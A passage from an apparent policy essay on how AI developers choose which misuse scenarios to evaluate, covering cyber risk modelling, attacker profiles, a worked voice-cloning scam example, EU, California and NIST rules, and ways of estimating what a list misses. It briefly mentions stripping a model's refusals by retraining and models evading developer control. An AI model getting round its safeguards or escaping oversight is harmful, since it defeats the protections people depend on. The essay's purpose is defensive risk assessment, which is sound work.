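Analysts check their choices with specialists throughout. They aim for a set of malicious uses that is small enough to study closely but broad enough to inform a decision about release.

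In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to cyberattacks. They kept nine scenarios that were historically common, realistic and likely to gain from AI, and dropped near-duplicates. They considered adding the attacker's intent and the target's defences as dimensions, but decided that the existing three largely determined both. They also replaced some vectors with fuller sequences of events, because an attack such as phishing is usually only one step in a larger crime.

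| RAND level | Type of operation | Scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | Stealing data with purchased passwords; phishing combined with software that steals information |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate | Denial of service; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Leading state-level institution | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
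| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | Espionage |

Murray and colleagues paired small-target scenarios with large-target ones to see whether AI would let the same attackers move on to larger, better-defended victims.

For each scenario, they estimated four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They broke down the chance of success by ATT&CK tactic, leaving out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. They rejected full attack trees because a tree would have to describe one particular network, data at that level are sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. They preferred ATT&CK to the kill chain because its larger set of tactics can describe both simple crimes and complex state operations.

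Some tactics still needed branches. Besides AND and OR, SaferAI uses one called CHOICE for cases where trying one method rules out the others. In the scam call, a family that has hung up on an unconvincing voice might ignore the text messages that follow. The fraudster would then have to pick one method, and would fool at most the 40% who believe the voice, rather than the 58% who would believe the voice or the texts.

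The estimates suggested that the best models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that the proportional increase was largest for amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios. AI therefore seemed to help with both the quantity and the quality of attacks, so tests of only one would miss part of the risk.

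Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either because they had bypassed its safeguards or because they used a modified open model. This is a sensible assumption for choosing what to test. But the resulting estimates would be the same for a well-protected model and an unprotected one, so a developer would still need to test the model's safeguards before drawing conclusions about release.

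### Who the attacker is

RAND's levels combine skill, staff, money and time into a single rank, but a group can be strong in one and weak in another. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six separate attributes, each divided into tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Expands what anyone thought AI could do |
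| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster does everything | An institution of 100 or more people with lasting collective knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities in sustained use |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
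| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five, which makes 12,500 possible profiles, more than any developer would test. Zhang wants testers to use the profiles to state their assumptions in advance, as medical researchers do when they register how they will analyse a trial. Rating each attribute separately also makes it easier to notice attackers that a single rank would hide, such as a small extremist cell with little money but expert knowledge and months to work.

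The profile can then guide the details of a test, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task. Five attempts might suit an impatient attacker with little money, while 100 would be more realistic for one who could afford to keep trying. Without a profile, testers have no clear reason to choose either number.

Zhang compared how twelve developers described attackers in their published safety policies as of April 2026. The descriptions varied greatly and were often vague. Magic, a company that builds coding models, gave one of the most precise. It described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing on breaking critical infrastructure. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors in its section on cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or CBRN weapons.

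Anthropic's policies distinguished people with basic technical training from moderately resourced teams with expert support, but only for CBRN weapons. They didn't describe cyberattackers in a similar way, although the company's threat reports describe real hackers in detail. Zhang points out that two developers may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, in which case their results can't be compared.

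Meta builds its scenarios through threat modelling. According to Zhang, Meta's April 2026 framework aims to model competent, motivated adversaries and to consider their money, computing power, and access to laboratories and restricted materials. For CBRN weapons, it distinguishes small cells with low or moderate skills from well-resourced groups of experts. For cyberattacks, it bases its threshold on the difficulty of the work, considering whether a model could find, much faster or at much lower cost, something that would take a team of human experts a month or more. This threshold is easier to measure, but it doesn't specify who would benefit if a model crossed it.

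Developers may define attackers more carefully in individual evaluations than in their written policies. Gaps in the policies matter most when a release is irreversible. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about.

The six attributes also leave out what the attacker wants. A fraudster who wants money and a man who wants to frighten his former partner could have identical profiles and both use a cloned voice. The fraudster needs the victim to believe the voice long enough to pay, while the other man may need only a recording that upsets his former partner. A team using Zhang's profile should therefore add the attacker's aim.

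### Working through a scam call

This example uses invented numbers to show how a threat model can lead to a choice of tests. The attackers are fraudsters who work alone, use a model through its ordinary interface, have less than $1,000 to spend, and want a quick payment. Without AI, they make 100 calls in total. Half the people they call stay on the line, a fifth of those believe the caller is a relative, and three in ten of those who believe it send money. With AI, the fraudsters make 1,000 calls and persuade twice the share of those who stay on the line.

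| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the person stays on the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the person believes the caller | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the person sends money | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Successful scams | 3 | 60 |

The totals come from multiplying down each column:

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60

Volume and persuasion are therefore the steps to test. Better persuasion alone would raise the number of successes from 3 to 6, and more calls alone would raise it to 30. Together they produce 60, because the extra calls are also more convincing. A developer that tested them separately and added the two increases would expect only 33.

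Murray and colleagues divide the credit for an increase like this in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's multiplier. Volume rose tenfold and the total rose twentyfold, so volume gets log 10 ÷ log 20, or about 77% of the credit. Persuasion doubled and gets the remaining 23%. Persuasion also has a ceiling, because 100 calls would produce only 15 successes even if everyone who stayed on the line believed the caller. The number of calls has no such limit.

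Testers need to divide "volume" further before they can test it, and SaferAI's separation of attackers from attempts is a useful way to do so. The original 100 calls might have come from ten fraudsters making ten calls each. The total could reach 1,000 because each fraudster now makes 100 calls, or because 90 more people have started committing the fraud. To test the first, testers could measure how many live conversations one person can run at once with the model's help. To test the second, they could give people with no experience of fraud a harmless exercise that requires the same skills and see whether the model lets them complete it. To test persuasion, they could use the live-call test of a cloned voice.

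The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. But a fraudster who makes ten times as many calls may reach less suitable people, so a smaller share might stay on the line. Banks could also respond by delaying suspicious payments. If that cut the chance of receiving money from 0.3 to 0.03, the 1,000 calls would produce 6 successes instead of 60. A developer should check these assumptions with people who investigate fraud before using the result to set its testing budget.

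### Attacks that already have a history

Critics object that threat modelling copies known attacks. ATT&CK records past behaviour, and Zhang observes that such records are less suited to anticipating people who have not yet acted. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that their procedure favours historically common scenarios. Experts had suggested to them that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with AI-driven worms.

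They reply that they were looking only 12 months ahead, and that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over that period. This is reasonable for a hosted model that the developer will test again next year. It is a weaker defence for a model with downloadable weights, which people may still be using and modifying long after those 12 months.

A rule that favours scenarios that seem likely to gain from AI also excludes those where nobody expects a model to help, even though testing is partly meant to discover where it does. Rodriguez and colleagues applied a similar rule when they chose their seven attacks. A team could guard against this problem by running a quick test on a few rejected combinations chosen at random. Most would probably show nothing, but a surprising result would reveal a weakness in the selection rule.

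### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates in these models depend heavily on judgement. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine. These experts used a version of the IDEA protocol to assess one scenario, ransomware against a small company. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how capable the model was assumed to be.

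For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different specialists. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated ones, some more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates showed AI reducing the damage, a puzzling result that Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the language model treating AI tools as a hindrance to attackers, and partly to its ranges being much narrower than the baseline's.

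The benchmarks add further uncertainty. The researchers used collections of hacking puzzles and software flaws to link a model's abilities to the chance of a successful attack. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people), yet amateur phishing showed the largest proportional increase. That finding may well be right, but it rests on the simulated experts' reasoning about persuasion rather than on direct measurement.

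Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but defend publishing them because they let experts see where they disagree. That is hard to do when a risk is "significant" in one report and "moderate" in another. To check their review process, they changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a specialist, who objected to all three. Only one person took part, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that reviewers notice bad numbers.

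A team choosing tests also needs less precision than one estimating damage in dollars. In the scam example, if the number of calls rose threefold instead of tenfold, volume would still contribute more than persuasion. The order would change only if the number of calls less than doubled. A rough model can therefore be enough to decide which step to test first, and the test then replaces a guess with a measurement.

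### Someone still has to name the harm

Threat modelling has to start from a chosen harm, which is a bigger problem than its rough numbers. An attack tree begins with the attacker's goal, so a team must choose that goal before drawing any branches. SaferAI's procedure also depends on such a choice. It combines every actor with every target, but its lists already define the kind of harm. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues measured all harm in US dollars for consistency, though they acknowledged that cyberattacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm. Such a model would barely count the harm done by a stalker who breaks into a former partner's phone, and combining hackers with infrastructure sectors would not identify the case.

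STRIDE and misuse cases depend less on choosing a harm first, because they start from a system or a function and can reveal harms the team had not considered. But a team using STRIDE has to choose which of the world's many systems to analyse. Misuse cases are easier to start, since a developer knows its own product, but a general-purpose model has so many functions that the team must again select a few. Threat modelling is therefore most useful once another source has identified a harm or a system worth examining. For the most severe harms, that source is often a government.

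## Taking the list from governments' stated concerns

The best reason to let public authorities set the list is that they know more than developers about the most dangerous threat actors. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that US agencies hold sensitive information about such actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios. A developer that models an attacker from public sources may test a step that real groups have already mastered, while an official who has read the case files could direct it to a harder step.

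Governments also answer to the people at risk. A developer profits from releasing a model, while other people would bear most of the harm from its misuse. Those people can vote out a government but have no say over a company's safety team.

A common list also makes it harder for developers to choose convenient tests. A company that writes its own list can choose uses it expects its model to handle well, and then truthfully report good results. If every developer has to test for the same harms, a missing result is easier to notice.

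### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice voluntarily to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The part on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover between 5 and 15 companies. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

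- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

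Signatories must also look for further risks:

1. They compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include threats to privacy and democratic processes, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent. Signatories must consider general research, incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel.
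2. They analyse the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.
3. They decide which risks qualify, add the four specified ones, and write scenarios for each.

The Code suggests gathering information from incident databases, expert panels, forecasts and interviews with members of the public, so a conscientious signatory would combine several of the other ways of making a list. The signatory then has to estimate each risk and reduce any that is unacceptable, and CSET notes that it must repeat this process until every risk is acceptable.

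### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

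Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the scenarios covered by California's definition of catastrophic risk. A model might help someone create or release a CBRN weapon, might itself carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without "meaningful human oversight", or might evade its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

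Because of its wording about oversight, the definition might exclude a cyberattack that a person supervises closely, however much the model helped. This matters because most of the misuse recorded in companies' threat reports involves people who direct a model.

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to developers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the largest developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

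### NIST's guidance on anticipating misuse

In its January 2025 draft, NIST asks developers to study existing models with similar capabilities before they train a new one, and to forecast what the new model could do. It then asks them to write threat profiles that each identify a threat actor, the sequence of tasks needed to cause harm, how the model's capabilities relate to each task, and the resulting harm. For each profile, developers are to estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm, taking into account the tools the actor already has.

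NIST also suggests that developers record how they selected the profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate. A reviewer could use that record to question an omission, which is much harder with only a list of completed tests.

The guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have finalised it. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* still listed it as in consultation in December 2025, and NIST's website presented it as a draft in March 2026. The guidance relied partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after NIST published the draft.

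The three texts treat the same misuse application very differently. The table gives a plain reading of each.

| Misuse application | EU Code | SB 53 | NIST's January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice produce a biological weapon | Specified risk | Covered if the casualties or damage could be large enough | Named |
| Helping a gang break into one small company | Not specified, unless it is part of a large-scale attack | Too small | Covered as a cyberattack |
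| Cloning a relative's voice to obtain money | Not specified, unless a campaign targets a large population | Too small | Not named |
| Making sexual images of someone without consent | An example for the wider search | Outside the definition | Named |
| Developing conventional weapons | Not specified | Not named | Not named |

Even if scammers using cloned voices took more than $1 billion from families in a year, their thousands of separate calls would be hard to describe as a single incident. A developer that took its list only from SB 53 would therefore have no reason to test for this kind of fraud, which is one of the best-documented misuses of AI.

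### From a clause to an evaluation

The Code's entry for CBRN covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". NIST's draft is detailed enough to show how a developer could turn that phrase into a test:

1. The developer chooses an actor. NIST describes three that are not states: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. "Barriers to entry" fits the last of these best.
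2. It chooses a barrier. NIST distinguishes technical, operational and motivational barriers. A model can't supply a laboratory, but it might help a novice work out why an experiment failed. The Aum Shinrikyo sect lacked this kind of practical experience.
3. It finds a safe substitute. Volunteers obviously can't make a weapon, so they attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills.
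4. It runs cheap automated tests of the same knowledge. If the results are worrying or unclear, it moves on to an uplift trial with novices.
5. It compares how many novices complete the procedure with and without the model. NIST recommends enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and close attention to the most successful ones, because a few people could pose a serious risk even if the average barely changed.

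The Code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misuse actors in the scenario would be, which affects the fourth step. If those actors could retrain a downloadable model to remove its refusals, a test in which the model kept refusing would prove little about what they could make it do.

This trial would still cover only part of the Code's entry, which also includes significantly increasing the impact malicious actors could achieve. To test for that, the developer might need to give the model to trained scientists, like those in Anthropic's biology cases.

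The Code also leaves developers to interpret "significantly". One company might count a doubling of the novices' success rate as significant, while another might require a tenfold increase. Both would have tested for the same official risk, so a common list does less to make results comparable than its supporters might hope.

### How government institutes choose what to test

Some governments also test models themselves. In February 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute, which had written NIST's drafts, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks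 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess rival countries' AI systems as well as American ones.

These announcements give the institutes' priorities but little of the reasoning behind them. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* shows that the US institute had already singled out similar areas. The institute added long appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse because it considered these domains high priorities for public safety and national security.

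The chemical and biological appendix recommends three criteria for choosing scenarios within a domain: how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add to what the actor could already do, and how likely models are to help the actor past a particular barrier in the period under review. A group with a professional laboratory might score high on severity but low on added risk, because it could succeed without the model.

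According to the same appendix, government officials may be able to describe real threat actors, what affects their chances of success, and how a new capability would change those chances for different types of actor. Suppose a developer plans to test whether its model can help a group plan an attack, but investigators know that such groups usually fail later, when they try to obtain materials. The investigators could tell the developer which stage to test without naming anyone. The Code also mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which presumably let a developer test a related skill without seeing the classified information.

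If a government puts a threat at the top of its list because of classified evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence is strong. CDT (2025) accepts that developers may need sensitive information to write accurate threat profiles and may be unable to share it safely. It still wants developers to consult independent experts, because their own employees have a stake in the outcome. Experts with security clearance but no ties to the developer could meet both concerns, though few people are likely to qualify.

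### What critics changed in NIST's guidance

Critics of the July 2024 version of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* objected to its method and its choice of harms.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, concentrated on method. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues complained that developers would struggle to tell whether the guidance applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 models already met the measurable parts of NIST's definition. They suggested that developers of weaker models could write fewer and less detailed threat profiles. They also wanted NIST to explain who should estimate risks, whether to use numbers, and how to combine different people's estimates. Because such estimates are unreliable, they preferred to base release decisions on what a model can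 do and whether its safeguards are adequate.

CDT and Data & Society objected to NIST's choice of harms. The draft left out bias, discrimination and hallucination, but they pointed out that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate or to spread convincing falsehoods. They feared that developers would take the omission as a sign to care less about misuse that mainly harms marginalised groups. They also argued that the harms on the list can't be separated from those left out. For example, sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, so a detection tool that works poorly on images of LGBTQ+ people would fail some of those most at risk.

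NIST received comments from more than 70 experts, and its January 2025 draft addressed some of GovAI's concerns. The draft suggests numerical and qualitative estimates, and mentions the Delphi method as a way to collect them. It also replaces a practice of setting an unacceptable level of risk with one of matching safeguards to capabilities. It still leaves out smaller, specialised models, although Schuett and colleagues had suggested extending the guidance to AI tools for biological design.

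The choice of harms changed less. The later draft no longer lists bias, discrimination and hallucination as exclusions, but it doesn't cover them either. CDT still called the draft a "marked improvement" and accepted that one document could not cover every risk. It welcomed the clearer statement of scope and stressed that developers should keep managing the risks NIST left out.

The introduction to the July 2024 draft listed models that "aid deception and obfuscation", which could have covered voice-cloning fraud. The January 2025 introduction leaves that item out.

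### Lag, politics and the risk of a ceiling

Official lists take a long time to write and may soon be out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter spent nine months on it. They recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Misuse can change a lot in two years, as AI-assisted hacking did between January 2025 and September 2026. The experts also warned that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and they called for a dedicated foresight unit.

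Policymakers can also give a risk more attention than the evidence supports, as they did after the 2023 student exercise on pandemic pathogens. NIST's later emphasis on marginal risk, which that exercise did not measure, partly addresses this problem.

National interest affects which harms governments list. The Code requires that a risk have a significant impact on the EU market, so an influence campaign aimed at voters elsewhere might not qualify. Governments can also misuse AI themselves, for example for unlawful surveillance, and they have a reason to leave their own conduct off the list. The Code does better than SB 53 on this point because its examples include threats to privacy, free expression and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power.

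Companies can also influence the list, even though governments are publicly accountable. According to a California Assembly analysis, TechNet, a technology trade group, was among those opposing SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. Late changes to the bill narrowed several definitions, added exemptions and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for each change, but the final wording came partly from negotiation, so it can't be read as a neutral ranking of dangers.

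CBRN weapons and cyberattacks appear in all three texts. This agreement is weaker evidence that governments have found the right risks than it would be if each had reached its list separately. Officials in different countries read much of the same research, and the Code states that its list took international approaches into account.

The most serious objection is that developers may treat a minimum list as complete and test nothing else. Tests beyond the list cost money, may delay a release, and could produce embarrassing results. The strongest answer in these texts is the Code's requirement that signatories look for other risks. They must do this at least before they put a model on the market, include open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected behaviour in their evaluations, and report on the process to the AI Office.

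The duty could, for example, lead a signatory to consider conventional weapons. They are not among the specified risks, but the Code mentions weapon-related capabilities beyond CBRN as a possible source of risk, and Anthropic's recent cases would count as relevant incidents.

But the Code's criteria may exclude common misuses. Sexual images made without consent are among its examples, but older and weaker image generators can already produce them, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and drop it. The Code also lets signatories treat additional risks less strictly. They must define measurable levels of danger in advance for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for others if such levels are unsuitable.

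To check whether the duty works, the AI Office could compare the lists that signatories submit. If nearly all of them contained only the four specified risks, signatories would in practice be treating the official list as a maximum.

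## How much any list leaves out

A duty to look for further risks helps only if the people looking can find them. One view is that a disciplined team would leave out very little, because lists have gaps when somebody skips a category, invites too few specialists or stops too early. The opposing view is that even a careful team will miss uses that nobody involved can think of, because every procedure depends on what somebody has already imagined. A taxonomy contains the harms its compilers had read about, and an attack tree starts from a goal that somebody supplied.

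The disagreement affects how a developer should spend its money. If following a procedure can make a list nearly complete, a better list is the best investment. Otherwise, more of the budget should go to measures that don't depend on a list, such as releasing a model to a few users first and watching what they do.

### A category for everything else

Nuclear engineers have faced this problem too. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chances of various accidents. Critics objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any analysis must be incomplete, and they worried about the accidents nobody had thought of.

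Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answered this objection by first defining risk. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each possible event therefore has three parts, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here, s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it would do. In the scam call to a grandparent, s is the call, p is the chance of it happening in a given period, and x is the money lost. Kaplan and Garrick keep p and x separate because multiplying them would make a rare disaster look the same as a frequent small loss.

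Under this definition, the risk people see depends on what they know. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said that reaching into the mailbox carried no risk.

Some people accept that every list of a reactor's possible consequences is incomplete but deny that this is a reason not to build reactors, because any alternative, including doing nothing, also has consequences that nobody has listed. A developer could make the same argument for releasing a model. The argument is weaker for publishing a model's weights, because a developer that waits can still publish them later.

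Kaplan and Garrick complete the list by adding a category, s with the subscript N + 1, for all the scenarios that the analysts have not thought of. Nobody can answer the complaint that a list is incomplete, but people can discuss what probability this category should have, even though they don't know what is in it.

Kaplan and Garrick point out that there is always some evidence about the scenarios a list leaves out. None of them has happened yet, since analysts would have listed any that had. They use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence arrives, to work out how much weight to give this evidence.

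A simple version shows how little it may be worth for AI. Suppose every release of a model has the same unknown chance of leading to a serious misuse that was not on the developer's list, and that all values of this chance initially seem equally likely. After n releases without such a misuse, the best estimate of the chance is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

After ten releases, the estimated chance is 1/12, or about 8%, but there would still be a one-in-twenty probability that the true chance was above 24%. Reactor engineers can combine years of experience from many similar plants, whereas AI developers have few releases to count. The next model may also be able to do things that none of the previous ten could.

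A clean record is also doubtful evidence when misuse often goes undetected. Developers may learn more from the surprises they do detect. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on Alan Turing's idea, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a developer has recorded 200 cases of misuse, including 30 applications that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next recorded case will be a new application is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

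This estimate covers only misuse that someone records, and it doesn't measure how severe a new case would be. It also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, so it is least reliable just after a model gains a new ability. It can help a developer decide how much to spend on monitoring and open-ended testing, which don't require anyone to name the misuse first, but even a good estimate can't identify which misuses to test.

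### What trained people miss

The most direct evidence of how much people overlook comes from experiments with STRIDE, the checklist of six kinds of attack on a computer system. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) studied 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students worked in teams on the design of an online newspaper system, after more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received. In the first two years of the study, the average team spent 25 hours on the task, about half of it writing up the results. It found 21 real threats, missed 39 and reported 5 incorrect ones. In the third year, teams analysed a version of the system with some security measures in place, and the results were similar.

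*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports on a shorter task, in which 110 master's students analysed a home monitoring system. Some teams used a version of STRIDE that examines each component separately, while others used one that examines pairs of components as they interact.

| Experiment | Teams | Correct threats per hour | Share of reported threats that were wrong | Share of known threats missed |
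|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 1.8 | 19% | 64% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | 0.5 | 24% | 69% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, single components | 14 | 4.35 | 40% | 38% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, pairs of components | 13 | 3.27 | 40% | 51% |

Teams that examined single components found a significantly larger share of the known threats, although the number they missed was not significantly lower. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and found no significant difference in speed or accuracy. It did not count missed threats, so its results neither support nor contradict the earlier difference in the share of threats found.

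The students in Scandariato and colleagues' study overlooked nearly two-thirds of the relevant threats even though they had a list of them, which suggests that limited imagination doesn't explain these miss rates. They had been told to use a published catalogue of threats. Two experts decided which threats in the same catalogue applied to the newspaper system, and any of those absent from a team's report counted as a miss.

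Scandariato and colleagues' study of student teams supports the view that better procedure can close many gaps. The most successful team found 53 threats and missed only 2, while the least successful found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more, so effort alone does not explain the difference. The researchers saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and their impression was that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students.

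The most successful team also reported the most incorrect threats (15). A developer who makes a more complete list of misuses may likewise include more that aren't worth testing.

The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them. A developer should therefore be wary of treating an easy threat-modelling exercise as a sign that the list is nearly complete.

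The experiment's results can't settle the argument about the limits of imagination, because the experiment could not measure whether people can imagine a threat that no one has catalogued. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a student who thought of a real but new attack would have received no credit.

The percentages do not carry over to AI misuse. Experienced specialists might miss fewer threats than the students did, but the students were analysing one system with about 50 pages of documentation, whereas a general-purpose model could affect almost any system or person. There is also no complete list of AI misuses to check against, so nobody can calculate what share a team has missed. It is probably still true that teams following the same procedure can produce very different lists, and that they may not notice the gaps.

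Experienced people also leave gaps. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compares two teams, seven people in all, at an automotive company. Both analysed a system for updating a vehicle's software from a mobile phone. One team used ordinary STRIDE and found 12 real threats. The other used a version that starts by identifying the most important things to protect and found 13, only 6 of which the first team had also found.

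Tuma and colleagues note that teams often overlook threats even when they try to cover everything. They suggest that leaving out unimportant threats on purpose is more sensible than missing important ones by accident. In their study, the team that started with what mattered most found eight high-priority threats, while the other team found four. The study is too small to show that this method is generally better, but instead of trying to list everything, developers can decide in advance which harms would be worst and accept larger gaps elsewhere.

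### Estimating what two teams both missed

No complete list of AI misuses exists, but a developer can compare two independent lists to estimate how many entries are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

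Suppose one team lists 20 misuses and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the misuses there are to find, its 20 entries imply a total of 30:

N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of entries they share. Together the teams named 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different misuses, so an estimated 5 are on neither list.

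Applying the formula to the two automotive teams gives a total of 26 threats. They named 19 between them, which leaves 7 unseen. In the researchers' second comparison, at a company where the participants had less security experience, the teams found 40 and 32 threats, with 14 in common. That implies a total of about 91, of which the teams named 58 and missed about 33. These are only rough illustrations because the teams used different methods, and methods that direct people to different threats reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

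For AI misuse, the more worrying error is an estimate that is too low. The formula assumes that a misuse found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. This is false if both teams have read the same papers or attended the same training. Suppose there are 30 more misuses that neither team could have thought of. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true total was 60.

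The blind spots don't have to be complete for this to happen. Suppose there are 30 obvious misuses, of which each team finds 80%, and 30 obscure ones, of which each finds 10%. On average, each team lists 24 obvious misuses and 3 obscure ones, or 27 in all. The expected overlap is

(30 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (30 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 19.5

and the estimated total is

(27 × 27) ÷ 19.5 ≈ 37

The teams would have named about 34 or 35 different misuses, so they would conclude that they had missed only about 3. They would actually have missed about 25, nearly all of them obscure.

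The result also depends on what counts as the same misuse. One team might write "impersonating a relative" and the other "cloning a grandchild's voice". If a stricter reader counted only 6 of the 10 shared entries in the original example as matches, the estimate would rise from 30 to 50. Before comparing the lists, organisers should therefore agree on how broad an entry can be. They should also give both teams the same brief, because assigning each specialist a different topic may produce more ideas but makes the overlap useless for the estimate.

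With those precautions, a high estimate is a useful warning that the list is far from complete. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that little is missing, especially if the teams have similar backgrounds. Developers could make a low estimate more informative by choosing teams that are unlikely to overlook the same uses, such as one of fraud investigators and one of engineers.

### A question that nobody had asked

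*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a blind spot of this kind. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, used machine learning to look for new medicines. A Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats invited the company to discuss at a conference how its technology could be misused.

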